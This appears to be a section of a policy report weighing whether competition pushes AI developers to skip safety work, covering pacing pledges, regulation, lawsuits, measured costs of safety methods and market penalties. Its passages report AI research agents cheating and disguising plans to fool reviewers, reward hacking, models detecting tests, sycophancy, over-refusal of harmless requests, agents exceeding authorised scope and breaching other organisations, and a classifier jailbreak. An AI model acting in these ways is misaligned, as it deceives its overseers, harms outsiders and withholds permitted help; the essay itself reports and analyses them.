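A company that fears losing its place has reason to ask its rivals to slow down too. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement in which they acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Racing officials can penalise a driver who overtakes, whereas the AI companies, as Siegler pointed out, had no formal agreement.

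The slogan for this kind of restraint became "pacing the frontier". In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (as xAI is now called) said the same day that they agreed, but this committed their companies to very little. As late as mid-November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to implement it.

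The most concrete promise was to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI matched it. Both have since let evaluators in, but thezvi finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have not given them the full access promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Companies can thus do less than they promised without openly breaking the promise.

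Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. The signatories include all five of the frontier developers counted earlier, which makes the Accord broader than any other promise of the year. But none of the seven followers signed, and the Accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It does not require gatekeeping. It also sets no limit on the speed of development, which is why Gan expected it not to slow the race.

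OpenAI had come to see the lack of shared rules as a problem for its own pauses. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's November essay, the company wrote that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that a developer that slows down alone can't know whether others are applying the same standard. OpenAI did not match Anthropic's six-week delay. It proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and raise each limit only when they can show that their safeguards are sufficient.

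OpenAI suggested measuring capability with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, along with other tests. A shared measure would help because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep pacing only if they find out soon enough when a rival speeds up. At present, perplexity is poorly suited to this. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it hard to compare between companies, and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures. The proposal also doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

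Promises of this kind may even be illegal. On 18 September, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. They trace the agreement to the replies to Amodei's September essay, and its beginnings to the July statement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

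Antitrust law requires proof of an agreement, and rivals who act alike have not necessarily made one. Publicly endorsing a competitor's proposal falls somewhere between acting alike and agreeing. Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI split its case from the others (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that decision doesn't settle whether the companies broke the law.

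If the subscribers win, the law will allow a company to restrain itself alone, which costs it the most, but forbid companies from agreeing to restrain themselves together, which would cost each of them less. That would strengthen step 3. If the subscribers lose, companies will be freer to make promises but will still face no penalties for breaking them.

### Rules that carry a penalty

Some enforceable rules do exist, and each covers a different group of developers.

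| Rule | Whom it binds | Main effect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export restrictions of June 2026 | Developers under US jurisdiction | Limits who may have a model | Models built abroad, and how carefully anyone tests |
| EU AI Act, with fines for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models sold or released in the EU, wherever they are based | Requires testing, reduction of serious risks and incident reports | Military models, and most models that a developer keeps for its own research |
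| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue whose models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Requires a published safety framework, which the developer must follow | Smaller companies, and the choice of safety method |

The export restrictions had the most visible effect, leading Anthropic to disable two of its models. So the US government can take a frontier model out of use even if its developer objects. It has not used this power to make developers test their models for longer. An export rule could stop Alder from selling a thoroughly tested model abroad while Birch sold an untested one at home.

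The European rules come closer to the kind of restraint that is missing according to step 3. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 15 times the fixed fee for gatekeeping and enough to make skipping all safety work not worthwhile.

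The law requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it leaves them a good deal of choice about how and doesn't prescribe gatekeeping. If Birch can satisfy the regulators with one month of testing, it still saves three of the four months it hoped to. The saving depends on how demanding the Commission turns out to be, and the Commission has been able to impose fines only since August.

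California's law instead mainly holds large developers to frameworks they write themselves. If Alder promises four months of testing in its framework and then skips them, the state can fine it. Birch would break no rule by testing less, because it promised less. The careful developer therefore takes on more legal risk, which gives both a reason to promise little. Thezvi reports that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the California law alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, or 1% of the fee for gatekeeping. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027.

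Followers can escape some of these rules by being efficient. California's rules apply based on how much computing goes into a model, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used far less for V3.2 than OpenAI did for GPT-5. A threshold high enough to exempt small companies may also exempt a strong follower. China's own 2023 rules require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, but the assessment deals largely with forbidden content and is no substitute for testing whether a model obeys its users.

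People who modify existing models are even harder to regulate. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its provider only if the changes take more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission also can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

Courts could impose a much broader restraint. In November, four non-profit organisations asked a California court to bar OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the organisations rely on the state's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of endangering public health. The court has not issued such an order. An order would bind all five frontier developers at once, but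 not the developers behind them. Four of the five also face a separate lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down.

Step 3 is therefore false if it means developers may do whatever they like. It is nearly true of a particular costly method such as gatekeeping, because no law described here requires four months of testing or a monitor on every answer. Existing rules set a minimum, and the argument applies to anything a careful developer does beyond that.

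A federal law could raise that minimum. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes one with mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Under his proposal, regulators could block the training or release of a dangerous model, and developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public. He heads a company that restrains itself, so his argument amounts to an endorsement of step 3. Congress had not passed such a law by the beginning of December, though Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions were growing.

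### Whether racing is forced

Proponents of the competition argument tend to assume that without enforceable rules, developers have no choice but to race. Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, disputed this in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), comparing developers to people standing on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. They can all reach it if they walk carefully. Someone who runs might get there first, but might also break the ice under everybody, including themselves. A person's best choice may therefore be to walk, even if others run.

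An invented example shows when this is so. Let the treasure be worth 10 to whoever reaches it first, with equal chances if Alder and Birch move at the same speed, and let broken ice cost each of them 20. The ice holds if both walk. It has a 30% chance of breaking if one runs, and a 60% chance if both do. Alder's expected payoffs are:

| | Birch walks | Birch runs |
|---|---|---|
| Alder walks | 5 | −6 |
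| Alder runs | 1 | −10 |

Alder does better by walking whatever Birch does, so no treaty is needed. Now suppose the ice is stronger, with a 5% chance of breaking if one runs and 10% if both do. Running then gives Alder 8.5 instead of 5 if Birch walks, and 2.5 instead of −1 if Birch runs, so both will run unless a rule stops them.

Whether developers are forced to race depends on how dangerous racing is and on how much one developer's caution reduces the danger for everyone. Grace's argument works best if the danger is high and developers know it. It fails under Tan's assumption that a rival will always deploy if you wait, because then waiting doesn't reduce the danger. It also fails for developers who think the danger is low, and they are likely to be the most willing to race, whether or not they are right.

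In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have held back from or slowed down, including human cloning, some kinds of genetic engineering and nuclear power. These cases refute the idea that somebody always builds whatever is profitable, but they are less reassuring about technologies that win wars. Several states built nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons while running a large secret programme to make them.

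The usual reply to Grace is that China would not hold back. Amodei gives this as one reason a full pause would be both infeasible and undesirable, arguing that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The objection is strongest against a long pause that only American companies observe. It is much weaker against a six-week delay, which would use up only part of the American lead. Thezvi thinks the lead is large enough to allow considerably more caution, and adds that the United States has other ways to slow China down.

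The argument from rivalry with China gets stronger as delays add up, since two rounds of gatekeeping could use up the whole American lead. To hold back for longer, American developers would need Chinese developers to slow down too, and none of the promises or American laws of 2026 requires them to. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't oblige either side to delay a model.

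## What safety methods cost in performance, money and time

If safety methods have only small drawbacks, careful developers have less need for rules that bind their rivals. Step 4 of the argument, that developers who avoid these drawbacks gain influence, depends on a safe system being worse for its owner than the same system without the safety method. Researchers measured several of these drawbacks in 2025 and 2026. The cheapest method probably added less than 1% to the cost of running a model, and the most damaging one removed all the gains a model had made from learning to reason.

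### Screening for misuse

A misuse classifier is a program that reads requests or answers and blocks those that could help someone do serious harm. It resembles the monitor in gatekeeping. The classifier uses computing power and blocks some harmless requests, which annoys customers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first classifier system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of requests. It mainly guarded against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers still got past it, for example by scattering the pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program. The team first tried a larger classifier that reads each answer together with the question, which made attacks harder but raised the cost by half.

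The team then found ways to avoid running the expensive classifier on every exchange. In the final version, a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity, checks every answer as the model writes it. The probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges as suspicious, and only those go to a separate classifier. The table compares the stages of this work. In it, a "serious weakness" means an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

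| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Customers' requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the old design still adds 23% to the cost of running a model, the newest adds about 0.8% (3.5% of 23%). It refuses 0.05% of requests, and some of those refusals are correct. The fall from 0.38% overstates the new design's improvement, because the version of the old design in the table refused only 0.073%. The newest system is certainly much cheaper than the two before it, but it may be no harder to beat, because its figure for weaknesses rests on a single successful attack in about 198,000 attempts.

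A probe could even meet Christiano's definition of competitiveness, which requires alignment's share of the total cost to shrink towards zero as models grow. The compute a probe needs grows with the number of layers in the main model times their width. The compute needed to run a typical model grows roughly with the number of layers times the width squared, so doubling the width halves the probe's share. The separate classifier may have to grow along with the model it guards, but it handles only a small part of the traffic.

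A few customers receive most of the wrongful refusals, which an average refusal rate doesn't show. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced Anthropic's first system, found that the system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general-knowledge test but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. A chemical company might leave for a rival because of a safeguard that most customers never notice. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

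Models also refuse harmless requests even without a classifier, some far more often than others. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested Anthropic's models on screening biological sequences, some of them from toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 38% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused only 7%. The two refused similar shares of the toxins (83% and 76%), so most of Sonnet's unnecessary refusals made it little or no more cautious about toxins.

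Cruder safeguards can have much larger drawbacks. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested one that questions the model up to four times about each request, which typically used about 1.4 times as many tokens as the model used without a safeguard. Another refused at least 76% of harmless requests to a Gemini model in one test setting. A developer who had seen only these two would have good reason to think that safeguards make a model more expensive to run and less useful.

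### Reasoning ability lost to safety training

Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at hard problems. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Safety Tax* with s1.1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. They trained it further on 1,000 harmful requests with suitable replies. One version learned from replies with a short, fixed train of thought followed by a refusal, and another from replies with long reasoning. They then tested both versions on mathematics, science and 1,000 new harmful questions.

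| Model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After learning to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With reasoned replies added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's accuracy by 31 points and left it worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Training on the longer replies lowered accuracy by 7 points but only halved the harmful answers. A developer who had to choose between these two would face a real alignment tax, though hardly any of it would be financial, because the safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips.

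The loss also depends on how well the examples suit the model. When Huang and colleagues used the longer replies on a different model, made by DeepSeek, its GPQA score fell by only 1 point. They suspect the loss was small because another DeepSeek model had written the replies. But the safety gain was also small, with harmful answers falling only from 51% to 42%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training is a separate, final stage. Developers don't have to train that way. DeepSeek says the last stage of R1's training aimed at helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. Researchers have also tried to protect reasoning during safety training, for instance by freezing the parameters most important to reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists this among several remedies.

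*SAVeR²* (2026) proposes another remedy, which rewards the model for safe behaviour that can be checked automatically, and aims to leave its reasoning intact. It defines the tax as

tax = max(0, score before safety training − score after)

so that a model whose score doesn't fall pays nothing. By this definition the tax can never be negative, and an improvement counts the same as no change. A measure like this can show that a method is harmless to reasoning, but not that it is good for it.

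Reviews of the evidence differ on whether some loss will always remain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the remedies leave a slight loss of general ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that the studies measure different things and don't justify assuming a loss is unavoidable. The second view is more careful, because losses from a few methods don't show that every method must cause one. But even a slight loss may matter to a developer that leads its nearest rival by a fraction of a point.

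### Keeping the reasoning readable

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a monitor can check the text for signs of a harmful plan. This works only if the text stays readable. Training the model to write clearly might make its answers worse, and the developer might also have to give up faster kinds of reasoning that nobody can read.

The loss in performance was small in the one direct test described here. DeepSeek's reasoning models tended to mix languages in their reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model with 7 billion parameters received an extra reward for keeping to one language. The model stayed about as good at mathematics and got slightly worse at coding. Reasoning in a single language is easier to read, but it may still leave out the model's real reasons.

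*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examined how much the written reasoning reveals about how the model reached its answer, which is closer to what a monitor needs. In the small models it studied, this was only weakly related to ability, and the relationship was positive for some models and subjects and negative for others. This is evidence against a fixed trade-off between readable reasoning and skill.

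The second cost could be much larger. Written reasoning is slow because the model produces it one token at a time. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a small Qwen model that gains 24% in accuracy by reasoning in writing but uses 4.5 times more tokens. Developers accept this expense because it improves the answers, so it isn't an alignment tax. It would become one if a model could reason just as well in a cheaper, unreadable form and the developer kept the written reasoning for safety.

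*RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a company's system for recommending items to users. Its engineers replaced about 2,840 tokens of written reasoning with 10 hidden tokens that don't correspond to words. Processing time fell by 71%, and the recommendations were about as good. The version with readable reasoning therefore took about 3.5 times as long. If time is a fair stand-in for computing, that is an alignment tax of nearly 250% on Leike's measure.

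Hidden reasoning may not do as well at writing software or doing research, which are much broader tasks than choosing items for a shopper. If it did, readable reasoning would be far more expensive than any of the classifiers, and a developer that gave up readable reasoning could offer a similar product at a fraction of the cost.

### Computing spent on safety research

Safety research also uses computing power that could have gone into making models more capable. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers publish how they divide their computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's own figure, safety work took about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. That is close to the 5% Gan assumed in his model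 of a takeoff.

If Anthropic moved all of that computing to capability research, capability research would have 6.4% more (100/94). If progress were proportional to computing, a year's work would then take about three weeks less. The extra computing would probably save less time than that, since researchers usually run the most promising experiments first. The figure leaves out salaries, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that some safety research relies more on people than on computing. Anthropic calls the 6% a conservative estimate. It covers one week at one company that advertises its concern for safety, so other developers may well devote a smaller share to safety.

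Some of the 6% also benefits the company. Many developers count research on why a model ignores its instructions as safety work, and this research also helps them sell the model.

### Alignment that improves the product

InstructGPT is the classic case of alignment training making a model a better product for its users. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so training on human feedback had made up for a hundredfold difference in size. The training also lowered scores on some standard language tests, but OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing in text from the original training.

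InstructGPT's comparison with raw GPT-3 is now out of date, because developers of commercial chatbots routinely train them to follow instructions. Birch would do so too, however little it cared about safety. A fair estimate of the alignment tax today therefore compares Alder's model with one that already follows instructions. That estimate doesn't count instruction-following, the largest benefit alignment has brought, as an advantage for Alder.

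*Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow instructions made its reasoning much easier to monitor but substantially worsened its performance. InstructGPT's success is therefore a poor guide to how such training affects a small model that has already learned to reason.

*Reward hacking* gives developers a newer reason to pay for alignment. This happens when a model finds a way to score well without doing what the task was for. *DeepSeek-R1* shows a training run in which the model's reward kept rising while its results in programming contests got worse. Fixing this fault is alignment work that also makes the model better at programming.

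When an AI agent cheats at research, it also wastes the customer's money, because the customer pays for work that discovers nothing and may believe the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) monitored AI agents doing research and caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same trained model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the test, or disguised a forbidden plan so that a reviewer would approve it.

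OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a more expensive example. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. If better alignment had fixed this in time, OpenAI could have had a new product to sell in October.

### What buyers can see

Customers can often tell when a model follows instructions better or does less reward hacking. *Visible alignment* corrects faults like these that buyers notice, so it can pay for itself. Buyers have little reason to pay for *invisible alignment*, which prevents failures that are rare or that a model conceals, because they can't tell whether they are getting it.

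The odds formula for selection shows why this matters. Suppose Alder's safety work lowers its yearly growth rate by c, through higher prices and later releases, and raises it by v because buyers notice the better product. Birch skips the work and gets neither effect. Birch's growth advantage is then

d = c − v

If c is 0.05 and v is 0.08, d is −0.03, and Birch falls behind by skipping the work. If buyers can't tell the two products apart, v is zero and Birch gains the full 0.05. The amount of harm the work prevents affects d only through what buyers observe.

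A failure can be common in the world and still invisible to each buyer. Say a model destroys important files once in ten million tasks. A firm that gives it 1,000 tasks a month has about a 0.12% chance of seeing this in a year, so it will reasonably choose a model by price and speed. If all customers together give the model a billion tasks a month, it will destroy somebody's files about 100 times a month. Those accidents may reach the news, and v then rises, but only after the damage. (Who pays for that damage also affects v.)

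Concealed failures are harder to deal with because even a careful buyer who tests the model sees nothing wrong, and the developer may not either. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, quoted by Wang and Soni for Reuters, warns that models may notice when they are being tested, which limits how well the company can assess their safety. It adds that some unexpected abilities may become apparent only after a model has caused a serious incident.

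Anthropic also told investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, but that it believes "the market will reward it". This is plausible for reliability, which customers can judge after a month of use, but much less plausible for work to prevent failures that nobody has yet observed, unless buyers trust someone else to look for them.

Buyers can also overlook performance lost to safety, which protects some methods that reduce it from competition. *Who Pays More for Safety?* had an AI judge compare answers from safety-trained models with answers from versions whose refusals researchers had disabled, using harmless questions that sounded risky. On two of the three sets of questions, the safety-trained models refused barely more often than the other versions, but they lost more helpfulness in most other languages than in English. When both versions answered, the judge mostly based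 its preference on how practical and complete the answers were. A Korean user who gets a slightly less complete answer never sees the fuller one, so has no particular reason to switch supplier.

A developer that uses its own models has another reason to pay for invisible alignment, because it would bear some of the harm if they misbehaved. According to Business Today, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Without any customer demanding it, an automatic monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. But a developer protecting itself has reason to spend only in line with the harm it expects to suffer, which may be a small part of the total.

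Existing measurements may also understate these costs, because researchers mostly measure methods that fit into ordinary training. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, a post about aligning AI built with today's techniques, describes two options for a developer. The first is to train a system from the start on a safe task, such as winning debates before a human judge, but the developer will then probably fall well behind rivals who use the best tasks and data available. The second is to build the most capable system possible and retrain it afterwards. This keeps the system competitive, but the retraining might change how it behaves without changing the aims it learned first.

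Nearly all the methods with low measured costs are of the second kind. They can remove many visible faults, but we can't infer from their costs what it would take to rule out hidden aims. If that required training models differently from the start, the tax could be much larger than 1% or 6%.

### Automated alignment research

AI systems may make some alignment work much cheaper. In an April 2026 demonstration by Anthropic, nine agents spent a total of 800 hours on a safety research problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they closed 97% of a performance gap for about $18,000 in computing. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

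Chen and colleagues tested the idea more broadly in August. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct in small open-weight models, including deception, reward hacking and flattery of the user's opinions. Five agents worked on each fault at once. Each agent read the literature and the others' results, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

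The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The researchers combined three to five such tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and then takes a root. A method that achieved 40% on one test and 10% on another would score 20%, and a method that achieved zero on even one test would score zero overall. This kept agents from fixing a fault in one setting and ignoring it elsewhere.

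The best methods reduced all ten faults on a test the agents had never seen, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Any method that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following was disqualified, so the best methods weakened those three abilities only slightly, if at all. The check could miss a loss small enough to look like noise, and it did not cover other abilities.

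For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison isn't fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the agents' best score came from roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck.

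An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost $128, while one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. The $4 doesn't include the chips used to train the models, so the real saving is smaller. However, the agents also ran the experiments, which the researchers did not.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to find a set of 2,400 training examples that brought an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an alignment audit. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. A 60-hour delay to deployment is tiny compared with gatekeeping's four months. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten chosen faults.

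All this work depends on having a test for the fault, because agents need a score to improve. Some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. Others may appear only after a model has worked alone for days, so checking each attempted fix would take days instead of half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. Automation is therefore likely to lower the cost of fixing testable faults first.

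It could also make failures harder to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves judgements that people find hard to check, and that AI agents doing this work could make systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors catch, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. A developer that missed such errors would have spent very little on safety work and would see no reason to spend more.

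## Whether customers, courts and insurers penalise unsafe AI

A developer that skips safety work keeps the savings, but if its model causes an accident, other people may suffer most of the harm. This is another externality, like the danger each lab in Gan's model imposes on its competitors. A larger externality makes step 4 of the argument more plausible, but the step fails if customers, courts or insurers make careless developers pay for enough of the harm.

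### How much is enough

Suppose Birch saves $300 million a year by skipping gatekeeping, counting the testing fee, the computing and the extra sales from an earlier release. Its untested model is 2 percentage points more likely each year to cause an accident that costs other people $50 billion. The extra expected harm is 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion a year, so the world loses more than Birch gains. Let f be the fraction of that $1 billion that comes back to Birch as damages, lost business or higher insurance premiums. Birch still profits from skipping the tests as long as

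$300 million > f × $1 billion

which means as long as f is below 30%. At 10%, Birch comes out $200 million ahead. At 50%, it loses $200 million.

So testing can be worthwhile for Birch even if it would pay for only part of the harm. But if victims can prove who caused half of the harm, and courts award them half of that, f is only 25% and Birch doesn't run the tests. Birch also acts on its own estimate of the danger. If it believes the tests would lower the risk by half a percentage point, it expects them to prevent $250 million of harm, and it wouldn't spend $300 million on them even if it were fully liable.

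Selection depends on whether the penalty falls on Birch alone. Growth or losses that both developers share cancel out of the odds formula, so a scandal that drives customers away from all AI companies equally would leave Birch's advantage over Alder intact. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving anyone's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation.

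### Customers who like the fault

Customers can punish a fault only if they notice it, and sometimes they prefer the faulty product. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that would win over simulated audiences. The training rewarded only success with the audience, but other things changed too:

| Setting | What the training gained | What increased with it |
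|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The models became more deceptive even when explicitly told to stay truthful. These increases are relative, so although disinformation on social media nearly tripled, its rate could still be low.

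The simulated customers could not return a product, warn their friends or sue, so the experiment covers only the stage before customers find out about a fault. Real sellers might lose their early gains once customers find out, but this would not happen with faults that customers never discover.

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company withdrew it within days, after widespread complaints and mockery.

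Public criticism can correct a visible fault quickly. But that August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic. After many users objected, the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Those users may have missed GPT-4o's warmth or style more than its flattery, but a developer that looked only at what its customers asked for could easily have concluded that its new model was too frank.

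Businesses may be more demanding. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei argued that companies want models that are easy to control and understand, and that this partly explains Anthropic's commercial success. This is plausible, because a bank whose AI agent transfers money by mistake bears the loss itself. But it has much less reason to care whether the model would help a stranger attack someone. The New Republic reports that, in a comparison of ten chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, only Claude and one other consistently refused to help plan violent attacks. Such comparisons show buyers how models differ, but most of the people those refusals protect are not Anthropic's customers.

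### Sales after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The incident is a rough test of whether customers punish unsafe AI, because it was in the news for weeks and business customers could buy similar models elsewhere.

OpenAI's sales appear to have risen sharply after the attack. On 13 August, a month later, The Business Times reported that the company's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. On 29 September, Axios put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. That would be a rise of about 75% in under seven weeks, but Axios relied on unnamed sources, and the two reports may not have measured revenue in the same way. Even a much smaller rise would count against the idea that a serious incident quickly ruins a developer's sales.

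Anthropic, which advertises its concern for safety, did not visibly benefit from the breach. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, but thezvi considered this disappointing by the company's standards and thought Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI. If many customers had left OpenAI because of the breach, Anthropic would probably have had a better quarter.

The breach may still have cost OpenAI revenue. If revenue would otherwise have reached $78 billion, the breach cost OpenAI about a tenth of that, and the published figures would look the same. OpenAI also began to release GPT-6 Astra in September, and thezvi lists that model's quality among the reasons for Anthropic's weak quarter, along with customers' dislike of several Claude models and problems with how long Anthropic kept customer data. Anthropic is also a poor comparison because Anadolu Agency reported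 at the end of July that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

Two months is also a short time for a large company to change supplier, especially one with a one-year contract. The victim was Hugging Face, so an OpenAI customer whose own data was safe could disapprove of the attack and still have no financial reason to leave. A breach of customers' own systems would better test how they respond to danger, but it would reveal less about whether they punish harm to outsiders.

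Estimating the penalty properly would require comparing similar customers, such as those whose contracts came up for renewal just before the attack and those whose contracts came up just after. Without that comparison, the episode can rule out a collapse in sales but not a moderate loss. The clearest setbacks for OpenAI came from its own decisions, since it stopped some of its training after the attack.

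### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic states its belief that the market will reward safety in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October to offer shares to the public. In the same document, the company says it may delay or withhold a model that needs more testing. It warns that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The New Republic quotes another passage, in which the company concedes that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

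Carelessness could also be expensive. According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, Anthropic expects that it could lose customers and revenue and face liabilities after a harmful incident. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also told investors that other developers may not take similar precautions. Customers might penalise a company for its principles as well. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic fears some will delay or cancel purchases because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

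These statements support both sides of step 4, but only weakly. Shareholders may sue a company that leaves a risk out of its prospectus, so its lawyers include anything that might plausibly go wrong. The risk section takes up 93 of 335 pages, but it doesn't put a probability on each danger or compare the losses from delay with those from accidents.

The law also focuses the prospectus on harm to shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else, and proposed that AI companies publish a second prospectus for the public. In the Birch example, an honest prospectus would have to mention the damages that Birch might pay but could leave out the rest of the $50 billion.

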